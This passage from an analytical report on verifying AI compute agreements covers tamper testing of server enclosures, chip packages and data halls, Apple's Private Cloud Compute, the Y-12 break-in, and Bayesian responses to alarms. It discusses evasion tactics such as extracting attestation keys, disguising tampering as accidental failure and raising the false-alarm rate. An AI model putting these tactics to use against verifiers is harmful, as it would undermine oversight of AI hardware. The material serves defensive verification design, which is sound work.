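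Suppose three groups of 20 comparable teams test the server layer, each group under a different condition. No real program could afford so many teams, but the illustrative results show what each stage measures.

| Test of the server layer | Teams that reached it | Teams that defeated it | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server alone | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Hall assumed lost | 20 | 8 | 40% |
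| Full route | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The rise from 25% to 40% comes from what an attacker gains by defeating the hall, mainly time and access. The further rise to 75% probably occurs because the four teams that got past the hall were better than average, and good teams also do well against servers. A test in which every team starts with the hall already defeated cannot detect this effect, because weak teams then reach the server too.

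Separate tests would have been misleading here. Four of 20 teams (20%) defeated the hall, so multiplying by the server's 25% predicts that 5% of teams will defeat both. Three of 20 did, or 15%. But the sample is tiny, and three successes against the server in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Full-route tests are therefore better for finding unexpected results than for measuring probabilities.

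### Varying what the attackers have

A test result means little unless the organizers record what the team had to work with. They can vary four things, shown here with example settings.

| Advantage | Weak team | Strong team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Public documents | Full design files and spare units for practice |
| Time | Two weeks | One year |
| Money | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Insider help | None | A repair technician or someone at a supplier |

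Trying every combination of advantages would take 16 tests for each layer. Starting with the strongest team requires fewer tests. If that team fails, weaker ones would probably fail too. If it succeeds, the organizers can remove one advantage at a time, for a total of five tests. This shortcut can miss advantages that substitute for each other. A team with $10 million might bribe a technician, and a team with a helpful technician might not need the money, so removing either advantage alone would change nothing. The organizers should therefore also remove likely substitutes together.

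If the operator is the suspect, some of these settings are required, because the operator starts out knowing the full design and has spare units and its own technicians. A team without these advantages is only testing protection against outside intruders.

The people who respond to alarms shouldn't know when a test is coming, and the organizers should also watch how these responders handle ordinary false alarms. Tests should measure the burden on operators too, because they may never install an enclosure that passes every attack test but raises costs more than they will tolerate. Petrie and Aarne require false alarms to be infrequent. They guess that operators would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% where a regulation demands it, and 20% with strong high-level support.

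### Measuring what carries over

For each layer, the team should list the tools, skills, people, keys and findings it used, record the days and money each one took, and mark any it had already acquired while attacking another layer. These records give designers direct evidence of dependence between the layers, which they would otherwise have to guess for the common-cause models.

Suppose separate teams need 30 days to defeat the hall, 60 for the server and 120 for the package, a total of 210, while a single team defeats all three in 130 days. If the layers had nothing in common, the single team would also have needed about 210 days, so carrying over tools and knowledge saved it about 80 days, or 38%.

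The total can hide the most important item on the list. A team might save 80 days because it had already set up a workshop, which is useful to know but not alarming. But if it saved them because a key from the server let it forge the camera's reports, the risk calculation should include the key as its own cause, and the designers should separate the keys before they improve any enclosures.

Teams should also repeat a successful attack on a fresh unit to see whether they have found a class break. If the first chip takes 120 days and the next takes two hours, 10,000 chips at that rate would take 20,000 hours, about a month of work for 120 people. If every chip takes 100 days, 10,000 would take a million days of work.

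When a test finds a flaw, somebody has to keep it secret. The operator may need to know about the flaw to install the fix, but the operator is also the party the verifier is worried about. An agreement should settle in advance who learns of a flaw, and the verifier may want to add temporary inspections before telling the operator.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for Apple devices to process themselves, is one of the few large AI services with documented protection at all three layers. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server may defeat some of its hardware security and extract data while the server processes it. Apple therefore tries to make attacks on many servers expensive and conspicuous, and to limit what an attacker gains from attacking a few.

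Apple's own chips provide the innermost protection by holding the keys and allowing only signed software to run. At the factory, staff inventory each server's components and take high-resolution images of them, then seal the server and activate a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, while an outside observer watches. The server receives a certificate for its keys only after this check, and a user's device won't send data to a server without one.

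These checks cover the period between manufacture and installation, which many designs leave unprotected. They compare the server with records made before it left the factory, which could reveal an implant added in transit. They also happen before the server receives any secrets, so a suspicious machine can be refused a certificate.

Each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, which limits the damage from a single compromised server. The equipment that picks the group has no information identifying the user. If each device encrypts its request for 20 servers chosen at random from 10,000, one compromised server could decrypt about 0.2% of requests. An attacker would have to compromise about 1,400 servers to have a 95% chance of reading a particular request. This works because the secrets are spread across many users, so it would not protect model weights.

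Apple operates the servers, but outsiders have some ways to check on it. It publishes the servers' software, and user devices will not communicate with a server running anything else. But Apple also designs the chips, runs the factory checks and issues the certificates, so all three layers share a root of trust that a verifier who suspected Apple could not rely on. A treaty could copy the sequence of checks, but somebody other than the operator would have to issue the certificates.

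Outside researchers have much better access to the software than to the hardware. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual machine that lets anyone with a suitable Mac run the server software, along with some source code and rewards of up to $1 million. The virtual machine cannot be used to find weaknesses in the tamper switch, and the published reward table has no entry for opening a server, although Apple considers any flaw with a significant impact for a reward. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports on a software flaw discovered by Drinor Selmanaj, who used the virtual machine, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026).

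### What the auditors left out

Apple also commissions independent examinations of the process that prepares its servers, and every quarter it publishes results covering the previous 12 months. In the report for the year to April 30, 2026, the auditors concluded that Apple's controls were effective. However, some servers are in buildings run by three data-center companies, whose physical security the auditors did not examine.

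Because of this exclusion, the report is not evidence about the facility layer at those sites, and so can't show that all three layers work together there. The exclusion doesn't imply that the buildings are badly guarded or that nobody has checked them, since companies often leave their suppliers' controls out of such examinations, and Apple reviews separate audit reports on the three firms each year. Auditors also check whether a company's controls operated as intended, which is different from trying to defeat them. The report treats persistent, well-equipped attackers as a limitation of controls like these.

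On June 8, 2026, after the period the auditors examined, Apple announced that it would extend the service beyond its own hardware by running some of the work on Google Cloud. The new servers use Nvidia accelerators, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. The goals are unchanged, but the design is different. Every Google server in the fleet appears in a ledger from which nobody can remove entries undetected. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

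Two vendors are better than one because an attacker with a stolen Intel key, like those extracted in the memory-bus attacks, could forge only part of the evidence. But the two roots may be in the same server, where one person with a few undisturbed hours could try to defeat both. A test should give a team the same access and time, and record how much of its work on one root helps with the other.

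Facility security may also matter more in the new design. Apple does not mention factory imaging or a tamper switch for the Google servers, and Google Cloud relies partly on the physical security of its data centers. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google, state that the platform meets Apple's security goals. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer and promised researchers access to live servers in a research mode. Testing on live servers would be more realistic than testing on a virtual machine, but this access would not by itself allow researchers to take the servers apart.

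### Three protesters at Y-12

Defenses that look strong in a plan can still fail in practice. On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee and reached the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. They did not get inside, but they painted slogans on the building and hammered on its wall before guards detained them. The US Energy Department's inspector general published an inquiry into the breach that August.

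| Protection | What went wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Fence sensors | They detected the intruders, but guards were used to false alarms |
| Cameras | One that covered the area had been out of service for about six months |
| Guards in the building | They heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work |
| Responding guard | The first officer on the scene was slow to take control |
| Oversight | Contractors and federal officials had not corrected earlier warning signs |

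The site had tolerated several of these problems. It had a backlog of repairs to security equipment and relied on temporary substitutes such as extra patrols. Each substitute may have been reasonable for a few days, but over months they let managers treat a broken layer as though it still worked.

The failures of fence sensors, cameras and guards at Y-12 had common causes, although the three use different techniques and an analyst could easily have classed them as independent. The repair backlog weakened the equipment, and the habit of expecting a harmless explanation weakened the response to both alarms and noise. The people responsible for oversight could have corrected either problem but did not. A data hall with daily repairs and frequent false alarms could develop the same habits. A test program should therefore include a site's existing faults, and the site should not repair them all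 the week before the test team arrives.

The staff must not see the test in advance either. Weeks after the break-in, a federal inspector at Y-12 found a copy of an upcoming security quiz in a guard patrol vehicle.

One case is enough to show that such a failure is possible, even at a site with a large security budget. It isn't evidence of how often layers fail together, since the inspector general investigated this intrusion because it had succeeded. The intrusion also didn't test the building's inner protections, or show how the site would have fared against attackers who wanted the uranium and had prepared to fight for it.

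### What an unbroken device is worth

Manufacturers sometimes offer the absence of any known break as evidence of security. Its value depends on how many qualified teams have tried. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing only failures is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

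| Qualified attempts, all unsuccessful | Success rate the results cannot rule out |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three attempts to break a device can fail even if most qualified attackers could break it. An attempt also counts as evidence only if the team resembles the attacker of concern. Tests by a hundred researchers with laptops may reveal a lot about the software without showing anything about how well the package would resist a state's chip laboratory.

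Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that a state could break a certain enclosure. Five university teams have studied it, and none has announced a break. If each team had a 5% chance of finding and publishing a break in a breakable enclosure, the verifier's estimate should fall only from 50% to 44%. If each team had a 50% chance, the estimate should fall to 3%. The public record would look the same in both cases, so the verifier has to know who tried, with what equipment and for how long.

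Successful attacks may also go unreported. A state that can open an enclosure has a strong reason to hide it, and a company that pays for a test may not publish an embarrassing result. Most of the enclosures discussed here for AI hardware don't exist yet, and outside researchers can't easily get the existing servers. Years without a publicly reported break may only mean that nobody had a unit to test.

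The overlap between two independent teams' findings can be used to estimate how many flaws remain, which is more informative than an absence of reported flaws. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. If one team finds eight flaws and another finds six, with four on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The teams have found ten of them, so about two remain. If only one flaw is on both lists, the estimate is 48, and about 35 remain. These estimates tend to be too low because both teams notice the easy flaws first. Two teams with the same training may also both miss a flaw that a state laboratory would find.

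## Revising confidence after one layer fails

When an alarm goes off in a working data hall, the verifier knows only that something happened, whereas the organizers of a test know who attacked which layer and with what tools. Four events can look the same at first: a false alarm, accidental damage, a deliberate breach of one server, and a class break that would open every server of the same design.

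| Event | What becomes doubtful | What does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarm | The sensor, and others of the same model or on the same power supply | The server and the chips inside it |
| Accidental damage, such as a leak or a seal torn by a trolley | The damaged server, from the accident until someone checks it | Other servers, unless the accident reached them too |
| Deliberate breach of one server | Its chip packages, any device that shared keys with it, and the other layers that the same operator could attack | Servers that other operators run |
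| Class break | Every device of that design, whoever runs it, and its reports since attackers could first have used the flaw | Layers with a different design |

A breach is mainly evidence about the operator, so it casts doubt on that operator's other layers and sites. A class break reveals a flaw in the design, and because the verifier can't tell who knew about the flaw, it casts doubt on all hardware that uses the design, including honest operators' hardware.

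An attacker can also stage an accident. In *A Systems Approach to Tamper Protection*, a Sandia paper on equipment for nuclear inspectors, Myre and Eaton warn that an attacker can push a device beyond its operating limits until it fails, so that tampering looks like poor reliability. They recommend simple labels that record excessive temperatures. A heat label inside a server's lid would show whether a dead sensor had been overheated.

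Myre and Eaton also divide the inspector's judgment into two stages. On site, the inspector either concludes that nobody has tampered with the equipment or, if the evidence is too ambiguous, collects more. Final conclusions come later, after a review of everything known about the facility. Easily read sensors, such as lid switches, are useful for starting an inquiry but prone to false alarms. Slower checks, such as comparing a surface with its recorded "fingerprint", help establish whether someone acted deliberately.

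### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far an alarm should change the verifier's mind:

P(tampering given alarm) = P(tampering) × P(alarm given tampering) / P(alarm)

Suppose attackers have tampered with one server in 10,000, and a sensor detects 90% of tampering but gives a false alarm on 0.1% of untouched servers. Among a million servers, it would flag 90 of the 100 altered ones and about 1,000 untouched ones. A flagged server therefore has only about an 8% chance of having been altered, even though the sensor is quite accurate.

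A second, equally accurate sensor can nearly settle whether tampering occurred or add very little evidence, depending on whether the two sensors share causes of false alarms.

| Evidence from one server | Altered servers that fit, per million | Untouched servers that fit, per million | Probability of tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One alarm | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Two alarms from independent sensors | 81 | 1 | 99% |
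| Two alarms, if one false alarm makes another 50% likely | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| One alarm, while an independent second sensor stays silent | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

A passing trolley might set off two switches on the same lid, so the second alarm raises the probability of tampering only from 8% to 14%. A fiber loop and a radio sensor are less likely to share a cause of false alarms, so a second alarm from that pair is stronger evidence. The last row, where the second sensor stays silent, is reassuring only if the operator couldn't have silenced it.

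The starting probability matters just as much. If inspectors have already found altered servers in the same row, they might put the chance that each neighboring server was altered at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. A single alarm would then mean a 90% chance of tampering.

### From one layer to the next

Once the verifier knows that the operator has defeated one layer, it should also lower its confidence in the others. In the earlier example with two types of attacker, the operator had a 10% chance of being strong, and strong attackers defeated any given layer with probability 0.82, compared with 0.02 for weak ones. After one defeat,

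P(strong) = (0.1 × 0.82) / (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.82

and the chance that the same operator can defeat a second layer is

0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.02 ≈ 0.68

| Layers the operator has defeated | Chance that the operator is strong | Chance that the next layer falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 82% | 68% |
| Two | 99.5% | 82% |

The second layer is physically as strong as it was the day before, but the verifier has learned something about the attacker. Repairing the broken layer therefore doesn't bring the 68% back down to 10%.

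The size of the increase depends on how much attackers differ in ability. If weak attackers defeat a layer 5% of the time and strong ones 55%, the average is still 10%, but after one layer fails, the chance that the next will fail rises only to about 33%. If all attackers are equally capable, it stays at 10%.

These figures apply to a confirmed breach. After a single alarm with an 8% chance of being real, the chance that the next layer would fail rises only from 10% to about 15%. It therefore makes sense to check whether the alarm was real before losing confidence in the other layers.

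### When an intact package is reassuring

Suppose the operator has defeated a server's enclosure and then tried to attack a chip package inside, but inspectors find nothing wrong with the package. This result is reassuring only to the extent that they would have noticed a successful attack.

| Chance that the inspection would reveal a successful attack | Chance that the package is compromised despite a clean result |
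| --- | --- |
| 99% | 2% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 10% | 65% |

With a 10% detection rate, the clean result barely lowers the original 68%, because inspectors would miss 90% of attacks. The rate has to be the one for strong attackers, who account for over 99% of successful attacks on the package in this example. An inspection that catches 90% of clumsy attacks but only 10% of expert ones therefore belongs in the bottom row.

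An intact chip package is no evidence against attacks that don't require opening it, such as rewiring the server around the chip. A valid attestation is also weak evidence, since an operator that has extracted the chip's key can produce one.

Evidence from another layer may be more useful. Suppose a camera that the verifier still trusts shows that the lid was open for 14 minutes and that the server never left the hall. If attacking the package takes days of laboratory work, the package is probably intact, whatever its surface looks like.

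Signs of a failed attack are more reassuring than no signs of attack, which might mean only that the operator hasn't tried yet. If inspectors find a damaged shield and keys that the chip erased in time, they know that the package withstood this particular operator, and the chance that the operator is strong falls from 82% to 46%.

### How nuclear inspectors recover from a broken seal

Nuclear inspectors measure an item once, then seal it or watch it with a camera so that they don't have to measure it again at each visit. This is called maintaining continuity of knowledge. The old measurement remains valid as long as the seal and the recording are good. A failed seal or camera breaks that continuity, but it doesn't show that any material is missing. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors finally resolve such an anomaly by verifying the material itself.

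If a seal breaks, even by accident, the state normally has to tell the IAEA by the fastest means available. Inspectors can "freeze" unverified material, isolating it until they can measure it. They then typically compare the new measurement with the records and apply new seals. If the figures don't match and nobody can explain why, the IAEA may conclude that material is missing.

Restoring confidence after a seal fails is manageable for fuel in a pool, where inspectors can see and measure it, but much harder for spent fuel in a sealed storage cask. Durham, Poulson and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of spent nuclear fuel in sealed dry storage casks*, explain that seals on outdoor casks can corrode or break during handling. If one fails, the operator has to take the cask back to a pool and open it, which is expensive and disrupts the facility. Ordinary radiation measurements can't replace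 this step because the shielding and outer fuel hide the fuel in the middle.

Durham and colleagues tested a way to check the contents of a nuclear fuel cask without opening it. They placed detectors on opposite sides of the cask and tracked muons, particles from cosmic rays that pass through thick steel and scatter more when they hit uranium. Measurements took about ten days at each detector position. The method could show with high confidence that several fuel assemblies were missing, but gave weak evidence when only one was missing. Wind shook a detector and made the data from one side of the cask unusable.

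Some gaps in inspectors' knowledge can't be closed. Schiff (2026), in *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline*, distinguishes between gaps in what is known about Iran's uranium and about its centrifuges. Inspectors could in principle count the uranium Iran had declared before the June 2025 strikes if Iran disclosed its location and allowed access, although some may be buried or destroyed. But Iran began restricting monitoring of its centrifuge production in February 2021, and the IAEA describes that lost knowledge as "not possible to restore". Schiff cites an estimate that if Iran made 10% more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites, more than 1,300 advanced machines would be unaccounted for. Even a cooperative government might not be able to reconstruct the full record, because the strikes probably destroyed documents, and several scientists who knew the program are dead.

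### Why altered chips are harder to verify again

After a gap in monitoring, measuring uranium again resolves most of the uncertainty, because a kilogram at a given enrichment is the same material regardless of what happened to it. A chip, however, may have been altered even if it is in its place and has the right serial number.

Chips are easier to count than to check for tampering. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests checking serial numbers first and then, for stronger evidence, asking the powered-on chip for an attestation. This is a sensible way to find out whether an exported chip is where it should be. After a gap in monitoring, though, the operator may have extracted the signing key, in which case the attestation can't be trusted. Checking the circuits can mean destroying the chip, because there is no nondestructive way to find a small edit in a working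 accelerator.

Establishing what the chip did during the gap is even harder. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure uranium enrichment at a nuclear site, but computation leaves no physical trace that would distinguish permitted from prohibited work. Unless trustworthy logs survive, a chip's past use is more like Iran's centrifuge production than the country's uranium stockpile.

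Replacing a suspect chip may therefore be cheaper than verifying it again. At $30,000 a chip, replacing the eight in one server costs $240,000. The verifier should keep the old chips, since a laboratory can take them apart to learn what the operator did and whether the same attack would work elsewhere. After a class break, replacement is a last resort, because new chips for 10,000 servers would cost $2.4 billion and would need a different design.

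This difficulty also strengthens the case for the IAEA's practice of pairing two different kinds of device, because inspectors don't have to measure everything again if one seal fails.

### Graded responses

An ambiguous finding is evidence that doesn't settle whether the operator has complied. Baker and colleagues propose responding in steps:

1. The verifier asks for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
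2. It investigates the suspicious site or staff more intensively than it could afford to do everywhere.
3. It uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, such as letting people inspect declarations that only automated programs had checked.
4. In extreme cases, it demands a pause of some or all of the operator's AI clusters while it investigates.

They also suggest partial penalties, which could apply while the evidence is still incomplete.

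For a single server, the corresponding steps are to question the operator, quarantine the server, inspect its inner layers, revoke its keys and replace the hardware. If a step costs C whether or not the server has been tampered with, and prevents harm H if it has, the step is worth taking when the probability of tampering is above C/H. The table assumes that H is $500,000.

| Response | Illustrative cost | Worth taking above |
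| --- | --- | --- |
| Question the operator and check the footage | $100 | 0.02% |
| Quarantine the server for five days | $2,000 | 0.4% |
| Inspect the wiring and packages | $20,000 | 4% |
| Revoke the keys and keep the server out of approved use for months | $100,000 | 20% |
| Replace all eight chips | $240,000 | 48% |

The quarantine figure uses a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, which Baker and colleagues assume for an H100. One alarm (8% probability) justifies an inspection but not revoking the keys, and so do two alarms with a shared cause (14%). Two independent alarms (99%) justify replacing the chips. Cheaper steps also produce information, so it usually makes sense to take them first, even when the probability is already high.

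When the operator is the suspect, the verifier should change the order by sealing the server and copying the relevant records before asking for an explanation. Asking first would reveal which server the verifier is worried about and give the operator time to remove the evidence. Quarantine has to keep the server from leaving the hall as well as from doing work.

The thresholds also depend heavily on what the server holds. If a breach could expose model weights worth $100 million, revoking the keys is worthwhile whenever the probability of a breach is above 0.1%, so a single alarm is more than enough to justify it. But revoking the keys helps only if the attacker hasn't yet copied the weights.

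The most drastic response is to switch off a whole site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to power off AI hardware whenever verification can't give sufficient assurance, with inspectors or approved devices continually checking that it stays off. Idling 80,000 chips for five days would cost about $19 million at the same rental price. If the chance of a violation is 8%, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the violation would do more than about $230 million of harm.

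### Overreacting and waiting

Enclosures that destroy a chip automatically, an option listed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), skip all of these steps. With the sensor in the alarm example, about 11 out of every 12 chips destroyed this way would not have been tampered with. Automatic destruction may be acceptable for protecting model weights, but it is a poor way to enforce an agreement. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification mechanism that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement.

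A harsh response to alarms also encourages sabotage, because a rival state or a disgruntled employee could set one off on purpose. A compliant operator would then have reason to leave the agreement.

The longer a verifier waits, the more evidence disappears, as cameras overwrite their footage and technicians repair the damage. Crisis Group reports that after Iran disabled 27 IAEA cameras, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that a longer lapse in monitoring would make the 2015 nuclear deal harder to revive, since nobody can enter an agreement without a baseline. An AI verifier that leaves a broken sensor in place for six months would have to treat the server as unwatched for those six months.

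The operator can also set off false alarms. If these raise the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that any one alarm is real drops from 8% to 0.9%, which is too low to justify an inspection under the table of responses. The verifier should therefore treat an unexplained rise in alarms as suspicious in itself. Baker and colleagues note that focused investigations help here because they burden the operator, which gives it a reason to prevent ambiguous incidents.

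Judging each incident separately also lets a violator escape penalties by keeping every incident ambiguous. Suppose ten incidents at one site each have a 30% chance of being a violation, and the verifier penalizes only those above 50%. It would penalize none of them, yet if the incidents are independent, the chance that all ten are innocent is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Baker and colleagues would counter this strategy with partial penalties, or penalties that apply with some probability. But the verifier should first look for a common innocent cause, because a single faulty batch of seals could explain all ten incidents.

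Disputes between states can stop the investigation. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium since June 2025, although the agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. Iran said that talks on inspections could not proceed while it was under military threat, and it worried that others might misuse information about its nuclear program. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that a week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

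A refusal to allow inspection is evidence of tampering, but its strength depends on how often innocent states would also refuse. Suppose the chance of tampering is 14%, and guilty states refuse inspection 80% of the time while innocent ones refuse 20% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance to about 39%. If innocent states would refuse just as often as guilty ones, because they fear an attack or the loss of secrets, the chance stays at 14%. Offering a less intrusive inspection can make a refusal more informative by removing some of the innocent reasons for it.

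Suspicion of tampering can wreck an agreement even without proof. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states may stop trusting chip monitoring if they think subversion is likely enough, leaving them only more burdensome options, such as full visibility into each other's work or powering off their chips. An agreement should therefore specify in advance who decides what an alarm means, how soon inspectors get access, and what happens if they don't get it. Requiring chips to receive regular approval would give AI verifiers an advantage that nuclear inspectors lack. Uranium remains usable during a dispute over access, but these chips would stop working if the verifier withheld approval, unless the operator had already defeated the mechanism that checks for it.
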